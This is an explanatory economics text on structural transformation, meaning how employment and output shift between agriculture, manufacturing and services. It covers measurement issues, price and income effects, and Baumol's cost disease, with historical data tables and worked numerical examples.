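# Structural transformation: how automation changes the industry mix, and what that does to growth, jobs and inequality

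## What structural transformation is and how it is measured

Structural transformation is the lasting change in an economy's mix of industries as the economy grows. *Growth and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2013) defines it as the movement of economic activity between agriculture, manufacturing and services that accompanies modern growth. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Simon Kuznets counted it among the six main features of modern growth. Automation matters here because machines change how much labour an industry needs for a given output.

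### Sectors, productivity and elasticities

An industry is a group of producers that sell similar things, such as car makers, banks or hospitals. A sector is a broad group of industries, and the usual three are agriculture, manufacturing and services. In *The growth of the service sector*, Shaw-Taylor (2025) puts everyone who does not make a physical product into services, including shopkeepers, nurses, lawyers and train drivers. The industry mix is the share of employment or output in each industry at a given time.

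The label "manufacturing" causes a lot of confusion because it can mean either factories alone or everything outside agriculture and services, including mining and construction. Herrendorf and colleagues use the broad sense, as does much of the literature. In the United States in 2025, manufacturing accounts for about 7% of jobs in the narrow sense and about 13% in the broad sense.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, and its growth is the part of output growth that does not come from added labour or capital. A bakery that buys a second oven and bakes more bread per hour worked has raised its labour productivity, but it has raised its TFP only if output grew by more than the second oven accounts for.

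Three elasticities come up constantly in this field:

- The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.
- The income elasticity of demand is the same thing for a one percent rise in income. Food has a low one: under Engel's law, households spend a smaller percentage of their income on food as they get richer.
- The elasticity of substitution describes how readily buyers or producers replace one good or task with another when relative prices change. Below one, the two are complements. Cheap televisions do little to reduce anyone's need for a dentist.

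### The path most rich countries took

Herrendorf and colleagues compiled employment and value-added shares over the 19th and 20th centuries for ten countries: Belgium, Finland, France, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. As GDP per person rises, agriculture's share falls, services' share rises, and the share of manufacturing (in the broad sense) rises and then falls. Manufacturing's share of value added peaks at a GDP per person of roughly $8,000 in 1990 international dollars, about where the growth of services speeds up. Even at the lowest incomes in the data, services account for around 10% of employment and 20% of value added.

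All ten of these countries got rich, so their histories can't show whether today's poor countries will follow the same route. Herrendorf and colleagues note this limitation.

The United States has one of the longest records. *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (Lebergott, 1966) estimates the labour force by industry, including enslaved workers, and the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the current figures. Manufacturing here means factories only.

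| Year | Farming, % of US workers | Manufacturing, % of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 74 | no estimate |
| 1840 | 63 | 9 |
| 1880 | 51 | 19 |
| 1920 | 26 | 27 |
| 1960 | 8 | 23 |
| 2025 | 1 | 7 |

The series combines sources that measure employment differently. Lebergott counted people aged ten and over, while BLS counts jobs. The BLS figure for agriculture also leaves out self-employed farmers, so agriculture's true share is somewhat above 1%. These differences are far too small to explain the trend. Much of manufacturing's later decline came quickly. Its share of jobs fell from 12.8% in 1996 to 9.4% in 2006, according to Monthly Labor Review's *Employment by major industry sector* (2007). Services, including government, now account for about 80% of jobs.

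Britain moved out of agriculture much earlier. According to *After 170 years of labour market change*, an Office for National Statistics release based on census data, agriculture and fishing employed only 22% of workers in Great Britain by 1841. By 2011 the figure for England and Wales was 1%, and services had grown from 33% to 81%. Manufacturing and services each had about 40% of employment in the late 19th century, and services first moved ahead in 1881. Shaw-Taylor gives services 76% of the UK labour force in the 2021 census, but that count covers a different territory and probably uses a different definition of services, so the lower figure doesn't show that services have shrunk. Cyprus Mail's *Britain's economy shifts to services as manufacturing hits record low* (2024) reports that manufacturing made up 9.2% of output in the second quarter of 2024.

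Between 1750 and 1850, the classic years of the Industrial Revolution, men's work in England and Wales shifted from agriculture to services, according to Shaw-Taylor's data on male occupations, which go back to 1381. Industry's share had grown earlier, in the 17th century, and did not grow in the 18th. The British record therefore also differs from the simple account in which workers move from farms to factories and only later to offices. Workers were needed to carry and sell the goods being produced, and transport workers rose from 2% of the male labour force in 1601 to 7.2% in 1851. The data cover only men because women's occupations are much harder to recover from the records, and a full count could look different.

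South Korea moved very quickly through the textbook sequence from agriculture to manufacturing to services. *Productivity Growth and Efficiency Dynamics of Korean Structural Transformation*, a World Bank paper, reports that agriculture's share of employment fell from 48% in 1970 to 5% in 2016. Kim and Topel, in *Labor Markets and Economic Growth*, report that it was already below 20% in 1990, when manufacturing's share was about 25%. Manufacturing's share has fallen since then. According to figures in the Korean newspaper Herald Business, it dropped from 17.3% of workers in May 2016 to 14.7% in May 2026, while the share in health and social welfare rose from 7.1% to 11.9%.

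The economist Jungho Yoo measures the speed of structural transformation by the time agriculture takes to fall from above 50% of employment to below 20%, according to K-Developedia's *Rapid changes in industrial structure*. This took about fifty years in the United States, from the 1880s to the 1930s on Lebergott's numbers, and about twenty years in Korea.

### Four measures of the same sector

The figures above mix shares of employment with shares of output, and the two can diverge. Economists use four measures of structural transformation, and many imprecise claims about "the decline of manufacturing" come from confusing them.

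A sector's employment share is its share of all work, measured in workers or hours. Its value-added share is its share of GDP at current prices. An industry's output is the total value of what it produces, and its value added is what remains after subtracting the goods and services used up in production (ONS, 2026). A bakery that sells £100 of bread and uses £40 of flour and electricity has added £60. Adding up value added across all industries, plus net taxes on products, gives GDP without double-counting inputs such as flour.

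The real output share values every year's production at the prices of one fixed year, so it reflects changes in quantities but not in relative prices. The consumption share is based on what households buy. Herrendorf and colleagues use a cotton shirt to show how consumption figures differ from value-added figures. In consumption figures, the shirt's whole price counts as spending on manufactures. In value-added figures, the price is divided among agriculture (the cotton), manufacturing (processing and sewing) and services (distribution and retail).

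A hypothetical economy shows how far these can diverge. It has 100 workers, all earning the same wage, and no machines or materials. At first, 40 people make goods and 60 provide services, including 10 who staff the shops that sell the goods. Each worker produces one unit, which sells for $1.

Some years later a goods worker makes two units in the same time, and a service worker still makes one. The factory price of a unit of goods therefore falls to 50 cents, while a unit of services still costs $1. Buyers respond by taking 60 units of goods instead of 40, which requires only 30 workers. The other ten move into services, which now employ 70, and ten people still staff the shops.

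| The goods sector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real output | 40 units | 60 units |
| Employment share | 40% | 30% |
| Value-added share (current prices) | 40% | 30% |
| Real output share (first-year prices) | 40% | 46% |
| Consumption share (shop margins included) | 50% | 40% |

At current prices, the goods sector's 60 units sell for 50 cents each, or $30 out of a total of $100, which is a 30% share. At the old prices, the same units are worth $60 out of $130, or 46%. The sector produces 50% more than before with 25% fewer workers, so it is shrinking when measured by employment or current-price share, and growing when measured by output or share at the old prices. The number of workers who have to move depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. If buyers had doubled their purchases to 80 units, all 40 workers would have stayed.

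Employment and value-added shares match in this example only because labour is the sole input and everyone earns the same. In real data they differ. Kuznets found that in the early development of the United States, the employment share of services rose considerably while their value-added share stayed almost constant. In poor countries, agriculture's value-added share is well below its employment share, so the average farm worker produces less value than the average worker in the rest of the economy.

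Consumption patterns can also differ from production patterns. Manufacturing's share of value added in Korea rose and then fell, as is usual, yet Herrendorf and colleagues find that the share of manufactures in Korean household spending was virtually flat during a period of rapid growth. Exports and investment can cause such a gap. According to K-Developedia, heavy and chemical industries supplied 92% of Korea's exports by 2008, including goods that few households buy, such as ships and sheet steel.

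Manufacturing's share of employment can fall even while factories add workers and make less, unlike in the toy economy, where they make more with fewer people. Between 2015 and 2025, American manufacturing gained about 324,000 jobs, but its share of employment fell from 8.0% to 7.4% because jobs elsewhere grew faster. Its real output fell by 0.2% a year, according to the matching BLS table, and its share of real output dropped from 17.3% to 13.7%. (These output figures include materials bought from other industries, so they are not shares of GDP.) An industry's share of jobs can also differ widely from its share of real output, as in private health care and social assistance, which accounted for 13.7% of jobs and 7.5% of real output in 2025.

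Another weakness of employment shares is that they depend on who is in work at all. Duarte and Restuccia (2026), in *Aggregate Employment and the Rise of Services across Time and Countries*, use a model calibrated to the United States, in which a one-point rise in the ratio of employment to working-age population adds on average 0.7 points to employment in services. They attribute about a third of the rise of services, averaged across countries, to changes in this ratio. The exact fraction deserves some caution because it comes from a model. Still, part of what looks like people leaving farms and factories for services may be people taking their first paid jobs in services.

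### Business cycles, occupations and outsourcing

A recession can also change the industry mix. Construction and factory jobs typically fall sharply, which temporarily raises the share of services. Separating structural transformation from the business cycle takes many years of data, because the transformation can speed up and slow down with the cycle. *Business Cycle during Structural Change* documents this for China, where agriculture's share of employment fell from about two-thirds in 1980 to about one-third. The move out of agriculture accelerated in booms and stalled in recessions. Someone with only five years of Chinese data could have concluded that the transformation was happening very fast or that it had ended.

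Structural transformation is also different from a change in occupations, because a worker's industry depends on what the employer sells, not on the job the worker does. Statisticians in Europe assign each business to an industry by its principal activity, as the Bundesbank's *Sectoral structural change and its impact on productivity growth* (2026) explains, so an accountant at a car maker works in manufacturing. If the car maker replaces welders with programmers, the work changes a great deal but the industry mix stays the same.

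The same rule creates a worse problem when firms outsource. Suppose a factory lays off its cleaners and hires a cleaning contractor. The same people may do the same work, but the contractor is a service business, so the statistics record a move from manufacturing to services. If enough of the rise of services were relabelling of this kind, there would be much less real change to explain.

In *Structural Transformation of Occupation Employment*, Duernecker and Herrendorf (2022) tested whether outsourcing explains the whole shift to services. Using data from 182 censuses in 67 countries, they sorted workers by occupation, which stays the same when a cleaner changes employer. They counted farmers, miners, craft workers and machine operators as goods occupations, and cleaners, clerks, managers and professionals as service occupations. If outsourcing explained the whole shift, service occupations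 would keep a constant share of total employment as countries got richer, and their share within the goods sector would fall as factories shed cleaners and bookkeepers.

Both predictions fail badly. In the curves that Duernecker and Herrendorf fitted to the censuses, service occupations make up 22.9% of all employment where GDP per person is $1,000 and 83.7% where it is $30,000. Within the goods sector, which consists of farms, mines, builders and factories, their share rises from 2.7% to 57.9%, so most of the sector's workers in a rich country do service work.

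Spending data support the same conclusion. Outsourcing changes which firm does the cleaning but not the composition of final purchases, and final spending in the post-war United States also shifted towards services.

Duernecker and Herrendorf can rule out outsourcing as the main driver, but they can't say how much it contributed, since factories may have contracted out cleaners while hiring even more managers. The occupation counts would also look much the same whether a firm automated its assembly line or moved it abroad, because the office staff remain either way. Relabelling does happen, and it may affect the numbers for any one country a fair amount, but it can't account for a shift this large.

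The remaining movement of work is real, and it raises three questions. Does the industry mix change because of prices, incomes, trade, machines, or some combination of these? How does the mix affect growth once most people work in services, where productivity has usually risen more slowly? And who gains or loses when work moves, given that laid-off machine operators are seldom the people hired as nurses?

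## Why employment moves between sectors: prices and incomes

Productivity growth moves workers between sectors in two ways. It makes the products of faster-improving sectors cheaper relative to others, and it raises incomes, which changes what people want to buy. Both happen in every growing economy, and economists disagree mostly about how much each one matters. The answer affects what to expect once productivity no longer grows fastest in goods production.

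### When one sector gets cheaper

The economist William Baumol described the price mechanism in 1967, and *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2004) gave it its standard modern form. In this model, every sector uses the same technology, except that TFP grows faster in some than in others. Workers and capital move freely, so wages and the return on capital are equal everywhere. All income elasticities are one, so a household whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything. That assumption is plainly false, but it isolates the effect of prices.

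Suppose TFP grows by 3% a year in goods and by 1% in services.

1. All sectors pay the same for labour and capital, so only TFP can make one sector's costs fall faster than another's. The price of services relative to goods rises by 2% a year.
2. Buyers shift towards goods. For each 1% rise in the relative price of services, they cut the quantity of services they buy, relative to goods, by e percent, where e is the elasticity of substitution.
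3. Relative spending on services is relative price times relative quantity, so it grows by 2 × (1 − e) percent a year.
4. Every sector combines labour and capital in the same proportions, so workers follow spending one for one.

In general, employment in consumption sector i relative to sector j grows at the rate

(1 − e)(g_j − g_i),

where g is a sector's TFP growth. The direction depends entirely on whether e is above or below one. Here is what happens to the slow sector, relative to the fast one, after 50 years with a gap of two points a year:

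| Elasticity of substitution (e) | Relative price | Relative quantity | Relative employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 2.7 | × 0.74 | × 2.0 |
| 1 | × 2.7 | × 0.37 | × 1.0 |
| 1.5 | × 2.7 | × 0.22 | × 0.61 |

At e = 0.3, the slow sector's relative employment grows by 1.4% a year and doubles in about 50 years, even though its output falls by a quarter relative to the fast sector's. At e = 1.5, its relative employment falls by about 39% over the same period. At e = 1, relative prices change but relative employment does not. In the 100-worker economy described earlier, where the price of goods halved, buyers' behaviour implies an e of about 0.36.

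For broad sectors, most estimates of e are below one, but the value depends a lot on how finely one divides the economy. Ngai and Pissarides give the example of typewriters and electronic word processors, where e may well exceed one and workers would move to the industry with faster TFP growth. So workers can move to the fastest-improving industries within a sector even when the fastest-improving sector is losing workers overall.

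The model can also produce the rise and fall of manufacturing. A sector's share of consumption employment grows when its TFP growth is below the spending-weighted average across all sectors, and shrinks when it is above. Suppose TFP grows by 3% a year in agriculture, 2% in manufacturing and 1% in services. While agriculture takes 60% of spending and the other two take 20% each, the average is 2.4%, so manufacturing gains workers. Once agriculture is down to 10% and services are up to 60%, the average is 1.5%, so manufacturing loses workers even though its own TFP growth is still 2%.

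The formula covers only what households consume. Factories also make machines for other firms, and in the model the number of workers making them depends on how much the economy saves and invests. Many industries sell mainly to other businesses. In the United States in 1990, 48% of output went into other firms' production and 43% to final consumers. Under the assumptions that Ngai and Pissarides need for steady overall growth, employment in serving other businesses doesn't respond to productivity gaps.

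Ngai and Pissarides point out that industries whose relative prices rise also tend to gain workers, as the mechanism predicts when e is below one. But if prices were the only cause and e stayed constant, people would buy fewer services relative to goods as services became more expensive. Boppart (2013), in *Structural change and the Kaldor facts in a growth model*, notes that Americans instead bought more services relative to goods. Ngai and Pissarides cite a comparison across countries in which the real share of services does fall slightly with income, so the price explanation fits some data better than others. For the United States, at least, something besides prices must be pushing people towards services.

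### When people get richer

Rising income is an obvious explanation for why employment moves between sectors. Suppose TFP grows equally fast in every sector, so that relative prices never change. A household spends half its income on food, and its income elasticity for food is 0.5. If its income doubles, its food spending grows by about 41%, and food's share of the budget falls from 50% to 35%, as Engel's law predicts. The economy then needs a smaller share of its workers on farms, even though TFP has grown no faster in farming than in other sectors. Income elasticities, weighted by spending, must average one, so if food's share of the budget falls, the share of something else must rise.

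Many older models explained this with subsistence needs. A household first buys a fixed minimum of food, then splits the rest of its budget in fixed proportions. As incomes grow, the minimum becomes a negligible part of spending and every income elasticity approaches one. The equations therefore make income effects fade in rich countries, regardless of the data. Boppart cites an attempt by the economists Francisco Buera and Joseph Kaboski to fit such a model to the United States, which could not reproduce the sharper rise of services after 1960.

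Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, built a model in which income elasticities can continue to differ across sectors however rich people get. Their data support this. In OECD countries between 1970 and 2005, spending on services relative to manufactures rose with income after they controlled for prices, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the relationship was equally steep in the richer and poorer halves of the sample. Estimates were also similar for American households above and below the median income.

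For the average US household, the estimated income elasticity is 0.37 for food eaten at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. These values change as budgets change. In 2000 the elasticity for manufactures was 1.15 in Tanzania, which makes them a luxury there, and 0.95 in the Netherlands, which makes them a necessity. A country that grows from Tanzania's income to the Netherlands' could therefore see manufacturing rise and then fall through income effects alone. The price mechanism produces the same rise and fall, so we can't tell from this pattern which of the two is responsible.

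### How much each contributes

Both effects have the same origin. A machine that halves the cost of making shirts lowers the relative price of shirts, and it also leaves everyone who buys shirts with money to spend elsewhere. In the model of Comin and colleagues, employment in sector i relative to sector j grows at roughly

(1 − e) × (growth of i's relative price) + (i's income elasticity − j's) × (growth of real spending per person).

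The part with (1 − e) is the Ngai–Pissarides result, and the rest is the income effect.

Prices and incomes often trend together for decades, so one country's totals aren't enough to separate their effects. Household surveys can help, because rich and poor households in the same region face similar prices. Comin and colleagues used a US survey covering 1999 to 2010, with 60,925 observations, and got an e of about 0.3. Indian survey data, from households with far lower incomes, gave similar income effects. For the long run, they used a panel of 39 countries, including Ghana, Taiwan and the United States, with an average of 42 years of data each. The panel gave an e of about 0.5, with a wide margin of error.

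They then split the employment shifts that the model predicts within countries into income and price effects. For agriculture relative to manufacturing, incomes account for 98% of the variance and prices for 2%. For services relative to manufacturing, incomes account for 84% and prices for 27%. The services shares add up to more than 100% because the two effects partly offset each other in this sample. Subtracting the 27% price share from 100% gives the paper's headline result that income effects account for at least 73% of the shift.

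This is a share of the *predicted* shift. The full model, including fixed differences between countries, reproduces 97% of the variance in agricultural employment relative to manufacturing, but only 57% for services, so it leaves a good part of the change in service employment unexplained. Prices also matter more in the OECD countries alone, where they account for 13% and 36%.

Boppart studied the United States from 1946 to 2011 and found a much more even split between price and income effects. Goods fell from 60% to 34% of consumer spending. Their price relative to services fell by 1.6% a year, and spending per person, measured in units of services, grew at the same rate. Because these trends were so steady, either effect alone would fit the totals.

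To separate the effects of prices and incomes, Boppart compared richer and poorer households in the same quarter, using survey data on about 165,000 households. The estimated income elasticity for goods was 0.78, far above the 0.375 needed for incomes to explain the whole shift. With this estimate, the model attributes 56% of the change in 1946 to incomes and 44% to prices. By 2011, incomes accounted for 47% and prices for 53%. The share due to prices grows because goods take up less of the budget, so a further fall in their price does less to make people richer. In the published version (2014), Boppart describes the two effects as of "roughly equal importance".

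Comin and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to Boppart's grouping of farm products with manufactures, and partly to the demand equations. Boppart's equations make the price elasticity of services fall as the economy grows, which automatically makes prices explain more, while theirs keep it constant. When they ran their own model on the United States alone, with just two sectors, goods and services, prices still accounted for only 26% of the variation.

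Some of this gap, however, may arise because Boppart splits an annual rate of change, while Comin and colleagues split a variance, which squares each contribution. If two forces push steadily in the same direction and one of them supplies 51% of the movement, its share of the variance is 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. Assuming Comin and colleagues calculated the US figure in the same way as their main results, it is compatible with prices accounting for about half of the movement, as Boppart found. In agriculture, a 2% share of the variance would still mean only about a seventh of the movement after the same correction.

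There is little dispute about agriculture. Fuchs had earlier concluded in *Economic Growth and the Rise of Service Employment* that farming declined mainly because of income elasticities, and that the shift from industry to services came mainly from differences in productivity growth. The reading that best fits all three studies is that rising incomes moved workers out of farming, while prices played a larger part in the shift from goods to services in rich countries, perhaps accounting for up to half of it.

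### Trade, capital and the number of people at work

Trade weakens the link between what a country's people buy and which sectors they work in, as in Korea's export industries. It can also reverse the price mechanism for a single country, because foreign buyers switch easily between suppliers. A country whose factories improve faster than its competitors' can gain factory workers, even if world demand for manufactures responds weakly to price.

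When Comin and colleagues controlled for exports and imports in each sector, their estimates barely changed (e went from 0.57 to 0.50). This is good evidence that trade did not distort their estimates of demand, but it is little help in estimating how many workers trade moved between sectors. Employment in a country that exports most of its factory output could still differ greatly from what the formula predicts.

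Many services are much harder to trade, so employment in them depends on local incomes. *Skipping the Factory*, a study of developing economies that move from farming straight to services, reports that service jobs have grown most in non-tradable consumer services such as retail and hospitality, especially in cities.

Sectors also differ in how much capital they use. *Capital Deepening and Nonbalanced Economic Growth* (Acemoglu and Guerrieri, 2008) showed that this difference can move workers between sectors even if TFP grows equally fast in all of them. As an economy accumulates machines and buildings, capital gets cheaper relative to labour, which lowers costs most in capital-intensive industries. Their relative prices fall and, if e is below one, workers move towards labour-intensive industries.

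The effect looks fairly small. Suppose 40% of income in one sector goes to the owners of capital and 30% in another, and capital per worker grows by 2% a year. In Ngai and Pissarides' equations, this has the same effect as a TFP gap of 0.2 points, a tenth of the gap in the table above. Acemoglu and Guerrieri's simulation of the United States from 1948 to 2005 also suggests a small effect. The labour-intensive industries' share of employment rises from 52% to 54% in the model, while the actual share rose from 49% to 56%. The simulation assumes an e of 0.76, and a lower value would produce a somewhat larger shift.

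Duarte and Restuccia attribute about a third of the rise of services to changes in total employment. They simulated each country twice, once with its actual ratio of employment to working-age population and once with the ratio fixed at its starting level. When more people work, household income rises, and in the model households spend the extra income disproportionately on services. Changes in the ratio are almost uncorrelated with growth in a country's income or productivity, so employment is a separate force. These changes may reflect falling barriers to women's employment in some countries and taxes in others.

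According to the 2023 draft by Duarte and Restuccia, employment in the United States rose from 66% to 78% of the working-age population between 1960 and 2000, while service employment rose from 42% to 62%. Of the 20 points that services gained, 12 match the growth in total employment and 8 match the fall in goods employment. Rising total employment accounts for 14 of the 29 points that services gained in Mexico, and 26 of 35 in Singapore.

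These are shares of the population, so they can mislead readers interested in the industry mix. Services employed 64% of American workers in 1960 and 79% in 2000. Duarte and Restuccia's 0.7-point gain for services is about what would have happened if new workers had spread across sectors in the same proportions as existing American workers. So where services are already large, rising employment explains a lot about the number of service jobs but less about their share of all jobs. Fuchs gives one reason to expect some effect on the share as well: families with working wives spend a larger proportion of their income on services.

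### If services become the fast sector

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a time when productivity grew faster in goods than in services. Rodrik (2026) argues in *The Quiet Revolution in Services* that a productivity revolution in services is under way and has already spread to developing countries. If productivity starts to grow faster in services than in goods, prices and incomes will push employment in opposite directions.

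The price mechanism reverses when productivity grows faster in services than in goods. Services get cheaper relative to goods, people spend a smaller share of their money on them as long as e is below one, and workers move back towards goods. With e = 0.3 and productivity growing two points a year faster in services, the price mechanism alone would reduce services' share of employment from 80% to about 67% over 50 years. The income mechanism still moves workers into services, because people spend a larger share of their budget on services as productivity growth makes them richer.

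Whether the income effect or the price effect is larger depends on elasticities that economists know only loosely. Suppose real spending per person grows by 2% a year. On the US household estimates of Comin and colleagues (an e of 0.26, and income elasticities of 1.20 for services and 0.83 for manufactures), services keep gaining workers relative to manufacturing unless productivity grows at least about one percentage point a year faster in services than in manufacturing. On the 39-country estimates (an e of 0.50, and income elasticities of 1.14 and 1.03), the threshold is only about 0.4 points. The relative price of goods in the United States fell by 1.6% a year after the war. If the relative price of services fell that fast instead, services' share would shrink on either set of estimates.

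If services came to use more capital per worker than goods do, further capital accumulation would also push workers out of services. Where foreigners can buy a service remotely, trade may shift service jobs to a country that is ahead of its competitors as its prices fall, at the expense of countries that are behind. If the share of people at work fell for any reason, Duarte and Restuccia's estimate implies that services would account for about 70% of the loss, regardless of which sector is improving faster.

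## Cost disease: whether the move to services slows growth

If productivity keeps growing more slowly in services than in goods, overall productivity growth should slow as services make up more of the economy. Baumol made this argument in 1967. Economists use the term "cost disease" for both this slowdown and the rising relative cost of services whose productivity grows slowly.

### Baumol's argument

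Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into progressive activities, where output per hour keeps rising, and stagnant ones, where it rises only now and then. The difference depends on whether people are buying a product or the work itself. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so the maker can cut those hours year after year. That is harder in teaching or live music, where the work is what people pay for. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, and playing it in half the time would spoil the performance.

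The argument then runs as follows:

1. Productivity grows quickly in the progressive sector and slowly or not at all in the stagnant one.
2. Wages in the two sectors rise together, because workers would otherwise leave the sector that fell behind.
3. The stagnant sector pays higher wages without producing more per hour, so its costs rise relative to the progressive sector's.
4. If people keep buying the two products in the same proportions anyway, the stagnant sector needs a growing share of all workers, and total growth falls.

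Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and not at all in services. Workers start out evenly split between the two sectors, and people always buy goods and services in fixed proportions. Total growth is then 3% times the share of workers who make goods.

| Year | Services' share of workers | Growth of total output | Price of services relative to goods | Output of each product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
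| 0 | 50% | 1.5% | × 1 | × 1 |
| 23 | 67% | 1.0% | × 2 | × 1.3 |
| 46 | 80% | 0.6% | × 4 | × 1.6 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.14% | × 20 | × 1.9 |

Output in this economy can at most double, because nearly everyone eventually works in services, and twice as many service workers produce only twice as much. If productivity in services grew by 1% a year instead of zero, total growth would fall towards 1%.

Baumol called only the first premise essential. That is nearly true for rising costs, but growth slows only if demand for the stagnant product stays strong as its cost rises. If people always spent half their income on each product, no workers would move. Service output would not grow, goods output would grow by 3%, and total growth, weighted by spending, would stay at 1.5%. The employment equation in the previous section covers the cases in between.

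Baumol expected people to keep buying some services as their prices rose, but not others. Retailing and higher education would therefore absorb a growing share of the economy's resources. Theatres, fine restaurants and hand-made furniture would shrink into luxuries, depend on donations, or be left to amateurs. Large stately houses had already almost disappeared, because running them took so many servants.

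### The drag in American data

Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested these predictions on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Relative prices did rise in the stagnant industries, and the shift towards those industries did lower overall productivity growth. Outside manufacturing, hours and employment tended to grow more slowly where productivity grew faster. But the real output of stagnant industries fell relative to that of progressive ones, so buyers did not keep the proportions fixed, and the American economy had a milder case than the one in the table. (Boppart's finding that Americans bought more services relative to goods is compatible with this, because some services are progressive.)

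Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, estimated how much the changing industry mix slowed productivity growth. Aggregate TFP growth is an average of TFP growth in each industry, weighted by value-added shares. They averaged the actual TFP growth of 63 industries from 1949 to 2019 twice, once with the shares of the time and once with the average shares of 1948 to 1952, and took the difference as the drag on growth. They did a similar calculation for labour productivity.

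| Period | Actual TFP growth, % a year | With the early mix | Drag on TFP growth, points | Drag on labour productivity growth, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–59 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 1959–69 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1969–79 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| 1979–89 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1989–99 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
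| 2009–19 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1949–2019 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Without the drag of 0.24 percentage points a year, TFP would have been 18% higher by 2019. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, TFP growth slowed by 0.82 points. With the early industry mix it would have slowed by 0.54 points, so the changing mix explains about a third of the slowdown. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, in a column for the economists' network CEPR, also attributed a third of the fall in labour productivity growth between 1947–67 and 1987–2007 to the changing mix, with the other two-thirds occurring within industries.

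The drag on TFP growth has shrunk since the 1980s, even though services kept expanding. The shrinking industries must therefore have lost much of their lead in productivity growth over the growing ones.

The drag on labour productivity is smaller overall, for two reasons. Many industries with slow productivity growth have high output per unit of labour, so moving workers into them raises the average at first. Many of them also added capital faster than others did. Structural transformation seems to have raised labour productivity growth in the 1970s, an odd result that probably reflects the oil price shocks, according to Duernecker and colleagues.

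Nordhaus's own estimates of the drag ranged from 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method. They are higher partly because he compared the first year's mix with the last year's, which treats the full shift as if it had happened at the start. His data also ended in 2001, before the drag faded, and counted hours without adjusting for workers' skills.

### Services that other businesses buy

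The table of goods and services assumes that consumers buy everything directly. In *Must the growth rate decline?*, Oulton (1999) showed that a shift to services can raise growth when the stagnant industry sells to other producers, as accountants, software firms and advertising agencies mostly do.

Suppose an economy produces only cars, using labour and business services, and business services use only labour. TFP grows by 2% a year in car making and by 1% in business services. An improvement in car making raises car output one for one. An improvement in business services also raises car output, in proportion to how much the car makers rely on those services. Total growth is therefore

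2% + (business services' share of workers × 1%).

If the share of workers in business services rises from 20% to 50%, the economy's growth rate rises from 2.2% to 2.5% a year, even though productivity grows more slowly in business services than in the industry the workers left.

This requires some TFP growth in business services, and it requires workers to move there. In Oulton's model, workers move if the elasticity of substitution between labour and bought-in services is above one. Business services get more expensive relative to cars but cheaper relative to labour, so a car maker has a reason to buy them in instead of employing its own workers.

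The same example shows a weakness in the fixed-mix calculation. Duernecker and colleagues measure productivity by value added, which leaves out bought-in services. When car makers add only half the value of a car, a 2% improvement in making the whole car shows up as 4% growth in their value-added TFP. Averaging 4% and 1% with the old 80–20 weights gives 3.4%, against actual growth of 2.5%. The calculation would therefore show a drag of 0.9 points from a shift that raised growth by 0.3 points. The error in the American figures is surely far smaller, because much of the real shift was towards services that households or governments pay for, such as health care. Still, the true drag may be below 0.24 points.

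For the UK, Oulton weighted each sector's TFP growth by its total sales outside the sector, including sales to other businesses. With 1995 weights, TFP grew by 0.94% a year from 1973 to 1995, compared with 0.85% with 1979 weights. The expansion of financial and business services added a modest 0.08 percentage points. The shrinking of mining and oil refining, where measured TFP was falling, added just as much. The shrinking of other goods industries offset part of these gains.

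Oulton also found that the weight of business services in the US economy rose between 1977 and 1992, but noted data in which TFP in finance, insurance and real estate fell over roughly the same years. If those data are right, a shift towards that sector lowered growth. The argument about intermediate services is sound, but a shift towards them makes the economy more sensitive to their productivity, whether it is rising or falling.

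### How stagnant services are

Baumol thought an activity's technology determines whether it is progressive or stagnant, so its classification is more or less permanent. Duernecker and colleagues sorted 37 American service industries by their labour productivity growth since the Second World War, and the results only partly support this view. Productivity in the 20 industries above the service-sector average, which they call progressive, grew by a combined 2.35% a year, faster than the 2.05% in goods. In the other 17, it grew by 0.33% a year.

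| Industry | Labour productivity growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| Broadcasting and telecommunications | 4.74 |
| Air transport | 4.50 |
| Retail trade | 2.12 |
| Performing arts, spectator sports and museums | 1.46 |
| Education | 0.65 |
| Hospitals, nursing and residential care | 0.11 |
| State and local government | −0.01 |
| Restaurants and bars | −0.50 |

Education, hospitals and local government look much as Baumol expected. But retailing, which Baumol gave as a leading example of an activity without lasting productivity growth, is in the progressive group. So is the industry that includes Baumol's horn quintet, though it also includes professional sport. Between the first and second halves of the period, 15 of the 37 industries switched groups, 11 of them from progressive to stagnant. Those 15 made up about a fifth of the value added in services.

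Some of the slow growth may be measurement error. Statisticians know how much money a restaurant takes in, but they have to estimate how much of any increase comes from better meals and how much from higher prices. Duernecker and colleagues give the example of expensive restaurants replacing cheap ones. The expensive restaurants use more labour per meal, so if the statistics don't capture the improvement in the food, measured productivity falls even though actual productivity may not have. Public services often have no market price, and Oulton considered their output figures meaningless.

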